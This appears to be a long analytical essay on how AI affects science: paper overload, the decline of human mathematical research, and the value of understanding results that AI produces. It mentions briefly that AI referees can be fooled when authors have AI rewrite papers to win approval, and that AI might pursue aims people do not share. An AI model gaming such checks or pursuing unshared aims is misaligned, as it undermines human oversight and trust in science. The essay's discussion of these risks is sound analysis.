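Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references. If a is 60, b is 20 and c is 20, the score is 0.4. If a better search tool had led 20 of those 60 papers to cite a few of the paper's references too, a and b would both be 40 and the score would be zero, even though the science is the same.

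Park and colleagues found that disruptive work makes up a shrinking share of science, but longer reference lists could produce part of that result. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the average reference list in computer science papers grew from 682 words in 2015 to 1,261 in 2025. If AI makes references easier to find, the measure of disruption could show a slowdown that is not happening. AlphaFold also does not rate as disruptive on this measure.

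Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge these flaws and rely on several measures together. The variety of phrases in paper titles stopped growing in the early 2000s. When Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, the scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, despite the huge growth in funding. In 1970, 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel prizes were from the previous 20 years, compared with 50% in 2015. That could mean that great discoveries are becoming rarer, or just that the committees take longer to recognise them.

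Together, these measures are good evidence that science now makes less progress per paper and per researcher. As the essay concedes, they are much weaker evidence that total progress has fallen. If the number of papers rose 500-fold while progress held steady, most of the extra papers added little, but they did not necessarily do harm.

### Could AI shorten the queue?

AI can also help review papers. If it did half the work of each review, the referees in the example could handle 200 papers a month, and the queue would disappear. Even if none of the extra papers were important, all nine important ones would again get through review. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest "reviewer agents" that check claims and look for inconsistent methods. Kapoor and Narayanan point to two projects, Black Spatula and YesNoError, that already use AI to find mistakes in published papers. AI can also repeat analyses,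 although the best agents on the BixBench3 test still failed to reproduce almost half of the published results.

AI referees are not yet reliable enough to work alone, and *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) describes their weaknesses. An author who learns what an AI referee tends to approve can have another AI rewrite the paper to match, and the referee's approval is then as weak a sign of quality as polished prose is now. Checks that don't depend on how the paper is written, such as rerunning the code on the original data, are more promising.

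Another reply is that the evidence is out of date. Kusumegi and colleagues' data end in June 2024, and most of the AI in Hao and colleagues' study is older machine learning. A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that it uses arguments about the chatbots of July 2025 to answer forecasts about far more capable AI. By late 2026, AI was solving famous open problems in mathematics, which is very different from helping people write more papers.

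More capable AI could reverse the narrowing. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises two models by the economist Joshua Gans, in which AI fills in the gaps between things that scientists already know. Moderately good AI makes it easier to work in familiar areas, so scientists stay there. They move into new areas only when AI is good enough to bridge wide gaps. The models are theoretical, so they show that a reversal is possible but not how capable AI would have to be.

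AI research itself does not fit the slowdown scenario well. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that some AI researchers now co-author close to 100 papers a year. Yet METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast after October 2025 as before, which suggests that crowding alone is not enough to stop progress. An AI company can test an idea on its own computers within days, so it does not have to wait for a referee or trust a published result. Crowding is a bigger threat in fields such as medicine, where scientists depend on findings that they cannot cheaply test for themselves.

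### Results that would confirm or refute the slowdown scenario

The most direct test would be to repeat a random sample of studies from before and after AI came into wide use. Suppose a field used to publish 1,000 papers a year, 60% of which held up when repeated, and now publishes 2,000. If 40% of the new papers hold up, the field produces 800 sound findings a year, up from 600. If only 25% do, it produces 500. Experts who do not know the studies' dates would also have to rate how important the findings are, because 800 trivial results could be worth less than 600 good ones.

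Comparing fields would help show whether a glut of papers is what slows science. If it is, progress should suffer most in fields where submissions have risen fastest and results are hard to test. That progress should be measured without relying on citations, for example by counting the treatments that succeed in large trials. It would be strong evidence against this scenario if those fields produced more confirmed results than before and papers by unknown authors were still being read.

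Journals could also run an experiment by randomly choosing which submissions get an AI check before a referee sees them. If the check caught errors that referees miss and important papers came out sooner, journals could fix the bottleneck. If authors soon learned to get weak papers past the check, Kapoor and Narayanan's warning would look much stronger.

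## How human research could come to an end

In the slowdown scenario, scientists keep working but achieve less. They could also stop doing research altogether, even if nobody forbade it. Funders, hiring committees, supervisors and students could each make sensible choices that together leave all discovery to AI. Mathematics is the best place to look for early signs, because AI has advanced further there than in any laboratory science. In September 2026 Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that if he proved any more theorems, he expected it to be for enjoyment or education, not "because I'm actually needed to prove it".

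### Machines as the cheaper choice

Suppose a foundation pays a postdoctoral researcher $100,000 a year to do research that yields two useful theorems, so each theorem costs $50,000. An AI system then finds a similar proof for $500, and an expert spends two weeks checking and explaining it for about $4,000. The foundation can now get 11 theorems for the price of one, so it stops hiring people to prove theorems and hires a few to check them. Once AI can do the checking and explaining for another $500, the foundation has no reason to hire the checkers either.

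The economic principle of comparative advantage implies that people will always have something useful to do, because computing time is limited and is best used where machines are furthest ahead. But that work may not earn them a salary. A foundation won't give a person $50,000 for a theorem that a machine can prove and explain for $1,000. Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, is more hopeful and expects more jobs than there are people to do them, in mathematics and everywhere else. Even if that is right about work in general, the jobs may not be in research.

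Ordinary results are already cheap to produce with AI. According to *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026), AI can produce a decent result, and sometimes an excellent one, within an hour and with little or no human help. Work on famous problems costs far more. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search cost $15 million or more, enough to pay 150 of the foundation's researchers for a year. But if the cost of running a model of a given ability keeps falling tenfold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated, a $15 million search would cost $150,000 two years later.

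Most universities employ lots of mathematicians mainly because lots of undergraduates take mathematics classes, as Baker points out in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*. Research money looks less secure than salaries that depend on teaching. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes a White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. That is only a proposal, and it is too early to measure what universities will do. American departments usually make their job and doctoral offers in the first months of the year, so figures reflecting the autumn 2026 proofs cannot appear before 2027.

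### When theorems stop earning credit

Mathematicians also work for reputation, and in *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) calls theorem-proving their only official currency. Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, warned in April that AI could make it worthless within a few years. Much of the value in mathematics comes from finding the right concepts and definitions, but the best jobs go to the people who prove the hardest theorems. That worked while a hard theorem was almost impossible to prove without a new idea, because the proof was evidence of the idea's value. Bessis made his name by solving a well-known conjecture using a definition from another of his preprints, which he considers the better work but never submitted to a journal. If a company's AI had solved the conjecture first, the definition would have done little for his career.

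*Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) describes the same change in Terence Tao's terms. It says that journals, prizes and doctoral programmes developed under "proof scarcity" and now face "proof abundance".

Researchers can also abandon a subject when its theorems are proved but not explained. Understanding AI recounts that William Thurston, early in his career, proved theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, so quickly and with so little explanation that other mathematicians left the area and it died. AI companies could do this to many areas at once. Math, Inc. took the credit for being first to formalise the sphere-packing theorem, and Bessis sees no reward left for anyone who tidies up its code. Patrick Massot, an expert on formal proofs, advised young people to choose less glamorous projects that companies are less likely to destroy.

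Bessis also imagined a company spending billions of dollars on the Riemann hypothesis and producing a two-million-line proof in Lean, though he didn't expect exactly that to happen. The real proof came seven months later and was more than eight times as long.

Departments could start to reward other work. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that new proofs have had. Etingof and Gerovitch would hire people based on talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring, and treat papers as weaker evidence. Hiring committees will need something like this to work out what an applicant did, because Baker, who sits on several editorial boards, sees them agreeing to judge the mathematics in a paper regardless of how much AI contributed.

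People can already earn some credit by building on AI's results. In the summer OpenAI announced an example of a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that no finite one can approximate. The example filled a gap between two papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, who quickly published a simpler version and took it further, according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession*. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard told the newspaper that the best models explain the easy parts of an argument at length and rush through the hard parts. For now, good explanations are scarce enough to reward. If AI learns to write them, they will lose their value as a source of credit, just like theorems.

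### Waiting for the next model

The prospect of better AI can stop people from working before that AI exists. Suppose a mathematician has an idea for a three-year project, and a new model will arrive in two years. With probability p, the model will be able to do the whole project in a week. If the mathematician starts now, switching to the model if it works, the answer takes about two years with probability p and three years otherwise. If the mathematician waits, the answer still takes about two years with probability p, but five years otherwise, because the three years of work begin only after the model fails.

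Ignoring the extra week, waiting saves an average of 2p years of work and delays the answer by an average of 2(1 − p) years. At p = 0.7, it saves 1.4 years of work and costs 0.6 years of delay. If a year of delay is k times as costly as a year of work, waiting pays when:

p > k/(1 + k)

| Project | Cost of a year's delay, in years of work (k) | Waiting pays if the model's chance is above |
|---|---|---|
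| A theorem that interests a few specialists | 0.25 | 20% |
| A method that other teams want to use | 1 | 50% |
| A treatment for a deadly disease | 9 | 90% |

The values of k are only illustrative, but they show why pure mathematics is more exposed than medicine, since hardly anyone is harmed if a theorem comes two years late.

Competition for credit makes starting a project even less attractive. If researchers get credit only for finishing before the model arrives or for succeeding where it fails, a project that begins now earns credit with probability 1 − p. At p = 0.8, a researcher works an average of 2.2 years for a 20% chance of credit, so the expected credit per year of work is about a quarter of what it would be if no model were coming.

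Researchers would have much less reason to postpone short projects. If the model has an even chance of succeeding, waiting for it would save an average of six weeks of work on a three-month project but delay the answer by almost two years. Long, ambitious projects would therefore disappear first. After two years there will be another model to wait for, so a person who makes the same calculation each time may never start.

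In *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (Computational Complexity, February 2026), Lance Fortnow raised the related possibility that AI could become so good that if it fails to resolve a conjecture, "you might as well not try". People would then have no reason to work on the problems AI can solve and little hope of solving the others. Fortnow expected something less extreme and advised a worried student to go into mathematics but be ready to change direction. So far, people and AI have failed on different problems, so a model's failure doesn't prove that people can't solve the problem.

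Waiting would end human research only if nearly every project were like the three-year one. Otherwise the mathematician can spend the two years on something the model is unlikely to do. The calculation also leaves out what people learn by doing the work, which may be the main benefit for a beginner.

### Fewer beginners, then fewer experts

Supervisors usually give doctoral students problems that look solvable, and AI can now solve many of them first. A student without a first result struggles to get a research job, and people who never do research don't learn to tell a promising question from a dull one. If this continues for decades, there could be nobody left who can judge the research AI produces.

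The decline would be too slow to look like a crisis at first. In a field of 900 experts with 30-year careers, about 30 retire each year and 30 beginners replace them. If the number of beginners halves, the field still has 825 experts after five years, 675 after 15 and 450 after 30. If recruitment stops, the last expert retires after 30 years.

Some evidence comes from other jobs. Trends Research cites studies that found employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 6% between late 2022 and mid-2025. These studies do not cover academic research, and the fall could have other causes. In mathematics the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Bessis quotes Ashvin Swaminathan, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, who has had far fewer requests for tutoring and sees students do very well on homework but much worse in exams. Baker quotes a colleague, Josephine Yu, who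 says that AI is "burning the ladders for the next generation".

But a student can learn from a problem that someone else has already solved. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He began with cubes, not knowing that Leonhard Euler had settled that case more than 200 years earlier. He failed, but he noticed a pattern in the differences between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6, or 3 × 2 × 1. He found that fourth and higher powers follow the same rule.

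Universities could therefore train mathematicians on problems that AI has already solved, provided the students don't ask AI for the answers. Somebody would still have to pay the students for the roughly five years a doctorate takes, and the students would need a reason to expect a job afterwards. Aaronson no longer knows what to tell his graduate students about their careers.

### When the best systems stay inside companies

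Some mathematicians may want to continue their research but lack the tools. The Navier–Stokes proof came from a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use, and Baker fears a future in which only people with access to very expensive computing can do leading research. If public models are always a year behind private ones, a university team will often work on problems that a company could have solved the year before.

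The best researchers then have a reason to join the companies. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in July 2026 and announced at the winners' press conference that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. Ken Ono had already left academia for the start-up Axiom. People would continue to do research at the companies for as long as they were needed, but the companies would choose the questions.

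Unequal access to AI, on its own, seems more likely to concentrate human research among those who have access than to end it. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, told Understanding AI that he pays $200 a month for OpenAI's Codex. That is $2,400 a year, far less than a laboratory scientist's equipment costs. He uses Codex to search the literature, fill gaps in proofs and review drafts, but plans each project himself.

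### What mathematicians asked for in 2026

On 2 June, Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 3,000 mathematicians had signed it by August. The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, take responsibility for what it produces, and try to find and credit the human work behind a result. It also asks funders to support laboratories independent of industry, and governments to regulate AI companies and invest in public computing.

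The declaration also says that automated systems should never get credit. Timothy Gowers objects to that clause, according to Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really*. He has thought since 1999 that mathematics will very probably end up without mathematicians, though he isn't happy about it.

On 24 July Terence Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices", as Howlett reports in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*. Mathematicians have many reasons for doing research, and solving hard problems long served most of them, because people who solved a problem also came to understand more and formed a community with others working on it. AI can now solve the problem without producing that understanding or community, so Tao asked mathematicians to state more clearly which goals they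 want to pursue.

In early August OpenAI invited about 40 mathematicians to its offices. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics", which described a scenario where AI produces so much advanced research that there is little incentive to keep human experts. Human expertise would then disappear, and there could be no high-quality mathematical research at all. Litt told The Washington Post that he considers this unlikely but that mathematicians need to act.

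The best reason to agree with Litt is in his earlier essay, "Mathematics in the Library of Babel". It imagines a library with a proof of every theorem and guides who can find and explain any of them. Litt thinks mathematicians would be thrilled, and would immediately ask how the proof of the Riemann hypothesis goes and keep working until they understood it. This is convincing about what mathematicians want, but it doesn't show that anyone would pay them to do it.

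After the same meeting, Schneier's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* argued that AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. The proofs of the next three months made that claim much harder to defend.

On 10 September, two days after OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result, Ken Ono spoke to about 150 students, postdocs and professors in Berkeley. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that he told them they might be graduating "into a profession that might not even exist" and needed to brace themselves. The audience was angry and interrupted every slide with questions. Ono's company sells AI for mathematics, so he has a financial interest in the forecast, but Aaronson had nothing more reassuring to tell his own students.

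The next day, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. More than 7,000 people signed it within a week. It objects to companies using unsolved problems as a benchmark for their models, because mathematicians solve problems mainly to gain understanding. It also says the companies rush to announce results, leaving no time to write them up properly, pick out the new methods and cite earlier work. According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), the declaration adds that mathematicians set problems for students partly to develop the abilities that research requires. The same week, a group of mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* says preparations for the association began before the Navier–Stokes news.

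Several people criticized the declaration. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), predicts that its objections "will not age well". Mathematicians have changed their idea of a valid proof before, as when they accepted proofs that relied on computers. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agrees with the declaration about the companies but says that mathematicians have not taken good care of their own students and ideas either. András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but does not want to leave problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

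Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October to discuss practical changes. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) calls on universities to change what they reward and to put students and early-career researchers first. It includes suggestions for hiring and review that departments can use immediately, though it says many of the recommended changes may mean more work for staff at first.

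A week later the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held a meeting in London. More than 300 people attended in person, according to Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), and over 750 attended online. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* reports that Ben Green, who convened the meeting with Jon Keating, opened it by saying that there could be a "golden age of mathematics" but that much of what mathematicians value was under threat. The discussion covered publishing, professional recognition and human understanding.

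These proposals mostly concern what institutions reward and how they train people. They could sustain careers when proving theorems no longer earns credit, and help beginners enter the field. They do much less about price, because a university that adopted all of them would still have to pay a person whose proofs a machine could supply for a few hundred dollars.

### Redefining the work

Jordan Ellenberg gave the usual reason for optimism in a 2014 book, *How Not to Be Wrong*. Computers have taken over many calculations that once counted as research. Mathematicians stopped calling those calculations mathematics and found harder things to do. Ellenberg thought that if machines took over today's research as well, people would reclassify it as "computation". Yu Deng, who also won a Fields Medal in July, expects people to supply the theories and frameworks while AI handles the technical details,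 and to keep redefining what counts as a detail as AI improves.

This works only while there is something harder left to do. Ellenberg made an exception for machines that completely surpass human mental powers. Tsimerman thinks that mathematicians who rely on theory-building are repeating an old mistake, because people once said that AI would never do mathematics, and later that it would never move from contests to research. The failure of those predictions does not prove that the next one will fail. Stronger evidence would be AI systems regularly inventing definitions that mathematicians chose to adopt.

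Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, reports the view of Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences that people will remain essential for identifying promising questions, supplying key ideas and assessing what AI produces. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI is less definite. After the August meeting, he described several possible futures for mathematics. It might become like software engineering, with hundreds of people working on a common problem, or like physics, with AI models in the role of particle accelerators. It might also become like museum curation, with AI making discoveries and people choosing among them.

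In the first two of Bubeck's futures, people still make some of the discoveries. Scientists who worked only as curators, critics and teachers would make none, so the profession could survive in those roles after human research had ended.

### Who would pay, and what chess shows

People might also do mathematics for its own sake. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, points out in Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* that salaries for pure research are fairly new. For centuries scientists relied on royal and noble patrons, other jobs or their own wealth. Galileo was supported by the Medici family, Pierre de Fermat worked in law and Charles Darwin was rich. Barak also argues that the public has a practical reason to keep paying for curiosity-driven research, because nobody can predict which of it will turn out useful. Number theory, which G. H. Hardy thought had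 no use in war, became part of modern cryptography. If a society handed such research to machines and got less from it as a result, people might not notice for decades.

Optimists' favorite example is chess. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but people still play, and Barak says chess is thriving. Baker expects people to keep doing mathematics for the same reason. Bessis thinks the comparison is misleading because chess, unlike mathematics, is a closed game with winners and losers.

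Whether human research survives also depends on who pays for it. Chess fans and sponsors pay to watch people compete, and the moves have no other use, so a machine that plays better is no substitute. Funders of mathematics want the theorems, or the trained people and technology that come with them, and a machine can supply at least the theorems. Some people might pay to follow a mathematician's struggle with a problem, but the struggle can last years and few people can judge the result. If a million fans each paid $10 a year, they could support 100 mathematicians at $100,000 each, about as many as work in one or two large departments.

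Teaching is a better source of income for mathematicians than an audience, because far more people study mathematics than would watch it. A lecturer could do research in the evenings, as Fermat did. Lecturers would have less time for research and might take on fewer ambitious projects, but people would still discover things for themselves. This would not help most of the sciences. A mathematician needs a desk and perhaps a subscription, but a biologist can't run a clinical trial as a hobby, and hobbyists can't get beam time at a synchrotron. Experimental scientists are safer for now because AI can't do all of their physical work. If robots took over that work, these scientists would have less to fall back on than mathematicians.

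### A slow decline or a sudden jump

How quickly human research ends matters as much as how it ends. Over 20 years, universities could rewrite their courses, try new ways of hiring and turn research posts into teaching posts as people retire. But a gradual decline is easy to ignore, since the senior experts are still there.

A sudden jump in AI capability would leave mathematics departments no time to adapt. A student who began a five-year doctorate in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, will finish in 2027. If AI proved the Riemann hypothesis by then, it would have gone from struggling with arithmetic to that proof within a single doctorate. Departments hire once a year and take longer than that to agree on new criteria. Bessis thinks mathematicians cannot make such a change properly under an outside deadline. He expects students to leave and funding to run out, but he also expects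 human mathematics to survive in a different form.

Even after a jump, professors with permanent jobs would keep them for a while, and grants often run for several years, so people could stop being needed within months and still draw salaries for a decade. A jump would also be easier to reverse in one respect, because a full generation of trained researchers could go back to work if the AI systems failed or their owners withdrew them. After a 30-year decline, nobody would be left to restart the field or teach beginners.

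### Catastrophe, halts and secrets

Some events could stop discovery by machines as well as by people. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) explains that 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Society wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, on 16 September. The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* expresses "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and says that none of its signatories has any significant involvement with AI companies. Baker mentions an Anthropic employee who had just resigned and put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Mathematicians have seen at first hand how fast AI is improving, which is good evidence about its abilities but doesn't make them experts on whether it will kill people.

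Governments or scientists could also halt research deliberately. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and they resumed after agreeing on safety rules the next year at a conference at Asilomar in California. Such a halt stops one line of research temporarily. A halt to advanced AI would instead increase human research, because people would again have to do the work. One mathematician, Weinreich, has proposed something similar for universities, which would reserve posts for mathematicians who avoid AI. Barak replies that anyone who cares about applications can't ignore what AI discovers, and asks whether an "AI-free" paper could cite a result that used AI.

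Discovery can also continue in secret. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, released on 5 December 2026, announced that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the United States government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods, which is reasonable if publication would help attackers. But other researchers can't check or build on the work, and may spend years looking for weaknesses the companies have already found.

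Secrecy has not ended research on cryptography before. In the early 1970s, mathematicians working for British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. The government kept it secret until 1997, but American academics found it independently and published it within a few years of its invention. Anthropic and OpenAI also made their discoveries separately, so other groups with similar models could probably find such weaknesses too.

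## Results that work but that no one understands

If machines took over discovery, people could still use what the machines found. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), computer scientist Hoda Heidari and philosopher Aydin Mohseni, both at Carnegie Mellon University, ask what would then be missing. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly. It can supply a vaccine for a new virus or a proof of an old conjecture, but it never explains why an answer is right, and people may be unable to work that out themselves.

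Heidari and Mohseni think people should use the oracle's answers. But nobody could explain why the vaccine works or continue the research if the oracle stopped, and somebody would still have to decide what to ask. They assume that AI does the main work of research more accurately, more efficiently and with less bias than people do, so that their argument does not depend on the faults of current models.

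In November 2026 mathematicians received an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Software confirmed it, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Levent Alpöge has since admitted that the figure of 250,000 pages for his written draft was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at about 60,000 pages, which would take almost five years to read at 50 pages a day, 250 days a year.

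### Knowing and understanding

People can take knowledge on trust. *Testifying Understanding* discusses an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, who imagines telling his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy now knows why the house burned down, but he doesn't understand it, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire.

Understanding means grasping how facts connect. A person can know that it is raining by looking outside, without knowing what causes rain, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021). "Grasping" is vague, so the philosopher Alison Hills lists six abilities it involves, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* sets out. They include explaining the matter in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion when the facts are slightly different. For example,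 a boy who understood why frayed wires caused a fire would see why frayed wires at his school are dangerous too.

Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into three parts. Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim and its assumptions, methods and limits. The antibiotic team has it if the scientists can explain how their compound damages the cell wall and why a test on one strain may not apply to others. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge a claim and, if necessary, reject it. A rival would show this ability by noticing that the team sequenced all the treated flasks on Monday and all the untreated ones on Tuesday. The third part is retained ability, which the team has if the scientists could still run and analyse the experiment after losing access to their AI system.

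No single scientist needs all of this. Heidari and Mohseni require only that people share it and pass it on to the next generation, so they worry about the loss of training for young scientists. They argue that understanding matters because it is valuable in itself, because it lets people notice and correct failures, and because a society can't really decide what to do with a technology that nobody in it understands.

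The practical need to correct failures is the most persuasive reason today, because an AI system that has been right so far may go wrong in a new field or pursue aims that people do not share. But Heidari and Mohseni concede that this reason would be weaker if people could independently confirm that AI was reliable and shared their aims. The case would then rest mostly on self-government and the value of understanding for its own sake, and people disagree about how much these matter.

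### Three tasks under the two-part test

Heidari and Mohseni derive from this account a test with two conditions for handing a research task to AI. The first, human understanding, requires that the scientific community can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and that it keeps the skills to do so. The second, human direction, requires that accountable people decide which questions matter and what the findings mean.

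Suppose the antibiotic team wants an AI agent to write its analysis code. The test allows this if the scientists understand the statistical method well enough to judge whether it suits their data. AI can correct a mislabelled axis on its own, but if it fixes a bug and the main result changes, the scientists have to understand what went wrong. A new doctoral student should write the code without AI until they can do it competently. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who learned a new programming library with AI's help later understood it less well, and were worse at finding bugs, than people who learned it without AI. The AI users did not save a significant amount of time.

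AI can also propose research questions, but a named researcher has to answer for the one the team pursues, give reasons for it and have real authority to reject the AI's top suggestion. Whether to study a rare, fatal infection or a common, mild one depends on what people value. Even if an AI could predict those values perfectly, Heidari and Mohseni argue, its prediction would not replace people's choice, just as a certain election forecast would not replace the vote. An election result gets its authority from people deliberating and voting. This argument works well for national priorities but less well, as they partly admit, for the thousands of small questions that scientists choose without public debate. A researcher could also meet the requirement to give reasons while approving the AI's first suggestion every time.

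When a journal sends out a paper, AI may check the statistics, code and references. A human referee, whose name the editor knows, has to understand the central argument and take responsibility for the recommendation. Peer review is partly a test of whether other people can understand the work, so the authors need to know if a referee can't follow it. Dividing the work this way saves referees some time, but Heidari and Mohseni accept that journals would also have to limit how many papers each author submits.

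Nobody can see whether a scientist consulted a chatbot in private. Heidari and Mohseni would therefore examine what people can explain without AI, in doctoral examinations, job talks and replies to reviewers. By Heidari's account, Claude suggested the wording of the two-part test in their own paper, and she adopted it with minor changes. Their rules allow this as long as they can both defend the test without AI.

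### Anaesthesia, lithium and the cost of delay

People could die if regulators insist on understanding how a treatment works before approving it. If a drug would save 10,000 people a year, and regulators delayed it for three years while researchers worked out its mechanism, the delay would lead to 30,000 deaths. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (Salatino, Scherp and colleagues, 2026) raises the case of a cancer cure that passes animal and human tests but that nobody can explain.

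Heidari and Mohseni would let patients have a drug that has succeeded in clinical trials while researchers look for an explanation of how it works. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete explanation, and they still use lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, without one.

Anaesthesia and lithium are good evidence against withholding a treatment that works until someone can explain it. They are much weaker evidence that medicine could do without understanding, because doctors understood a great deal about both treatments even though they didn't know the mechanism. People designed the studies and could argue about the results. An anaesthetist watches the patient's breathing and adjusts the dose. Doctors measure lithium in the blood because slightly too much is poisonous.

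Medicine has also had only a limited number of unexplained drugs to deal with. If patients took 100 such drugs in various combinations, there would be 4,950 possible pairs, and doctors would have no known mechanisms to help them predict which pairs were dangerous. Not knowing how lithium works also makes it harder to design a safer replacement.

The objection still applies to the research itself, which might go faster if nobody stopped to understand each step. For emergencies, Heidari and Mohseni propose an "urgent-need track" on which AI could do the whole investigation and interpret the results. The stakes would have to be exceptional, and the people affected or their representatives would have to approve it democratically. Researchers would have to disclose that they had used the track and prioritize the results for later explanation. In a fast-spreading epidemic, a democratic decision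 could take too long unless governments had agreed on the rules beforehand.

### Is reliability enough?

Scientists already rely on many things they don't understand. Few physicists can derive all the results that their instruments depend on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni argue that in these cases somebody else does understand, such as the engineer who built the instrument, and people can question that person. With AI there may be nobody to ask. Another difference is that earlier tools automated particular steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can also do the checking.

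The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked more cases than any person could. Mathematicians argued about whether this was a proof, but came to accept it, partly because people had designed the strategy and could understand the program. An AI-written proof, by contrast, may have no strategy that any person understands.

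Philosophers disagree about whether this matters. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the widely held view that scientists who depend on one another's work must trust each other, and that such trust is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do. Nobody can vouch for everything an opaque neural network has learned. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample, arguing that scientists can rely on its predictions without understanding them because trustworthy researchers have tested how often the predictions are right. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes a general version of this view, computational reliabilism, which holds that scientists may believe an AI system's results if its process gives trustworthy results most of the time.

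Ortmann's argument is convincing for AlphaFold, because researchers could test its predictions against a large archive of experimental structures, but it is less convincing where no such archive exists. Suppose a model correctly predicts whether a compound kills bacteria for 950 of 1,000 familiar compounds, and a chemist then uses it on a new class. The 95% success rate is weak evidence of how accurate the model will be on that class. A chemist who knew what the model relied on could at least guess whether it still applied.

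Whether a result is useful without an explanation also depends on what scientists want from it. A company that needs a protein's shape to design a drug can manage with a reliable prediction, but a biologist who wants to know why the protein folds that way needs an explanation.

### Could AI do the understanding, or the explaining?

In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) want institutions to govern AI as an "epistemic actor", a participant in making knowledge, rather than a mere instrument. If an AI system can propose, explain and criticise theories, perhaps it belongs to the scientific community and its understanding is part of the community's.

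Heidari and Mohseni answer that the aim of science is human understanding, so a machine's understanding would not meet it. This comes close to settling the question by definition. Their better reply, about control, is that people who live by theories only machines understand cannot contest those theories. They also point out that AI systems currently have no reputation at stake in their claims and face no professional sanctions, but accept that this could change. Jimenez and colleagues also say that scientists work to understand nature, so they don't dispute the aim itself.

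More promisingly, AI may explain its results to people, perhaps better than most human authors do. *Testifying Understanding* argues, contrary to what philosophers often say, that one person can sometimes give another understanding just by telling them something, if the listener has the right background. For example, an electrician who is told that faulty wiring caused a fire understands at once why it happened. A few good sentences from an AI might likewise be enough for an expert to understand a result.

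People can come to understand a proof that AI found first, as has already happened with the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis says that the real parts of the zeta function's zeros stay at least a fixed distance from 1. AI proved it, and human experts then unpacked the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). One mathematician called the implications "staggering".

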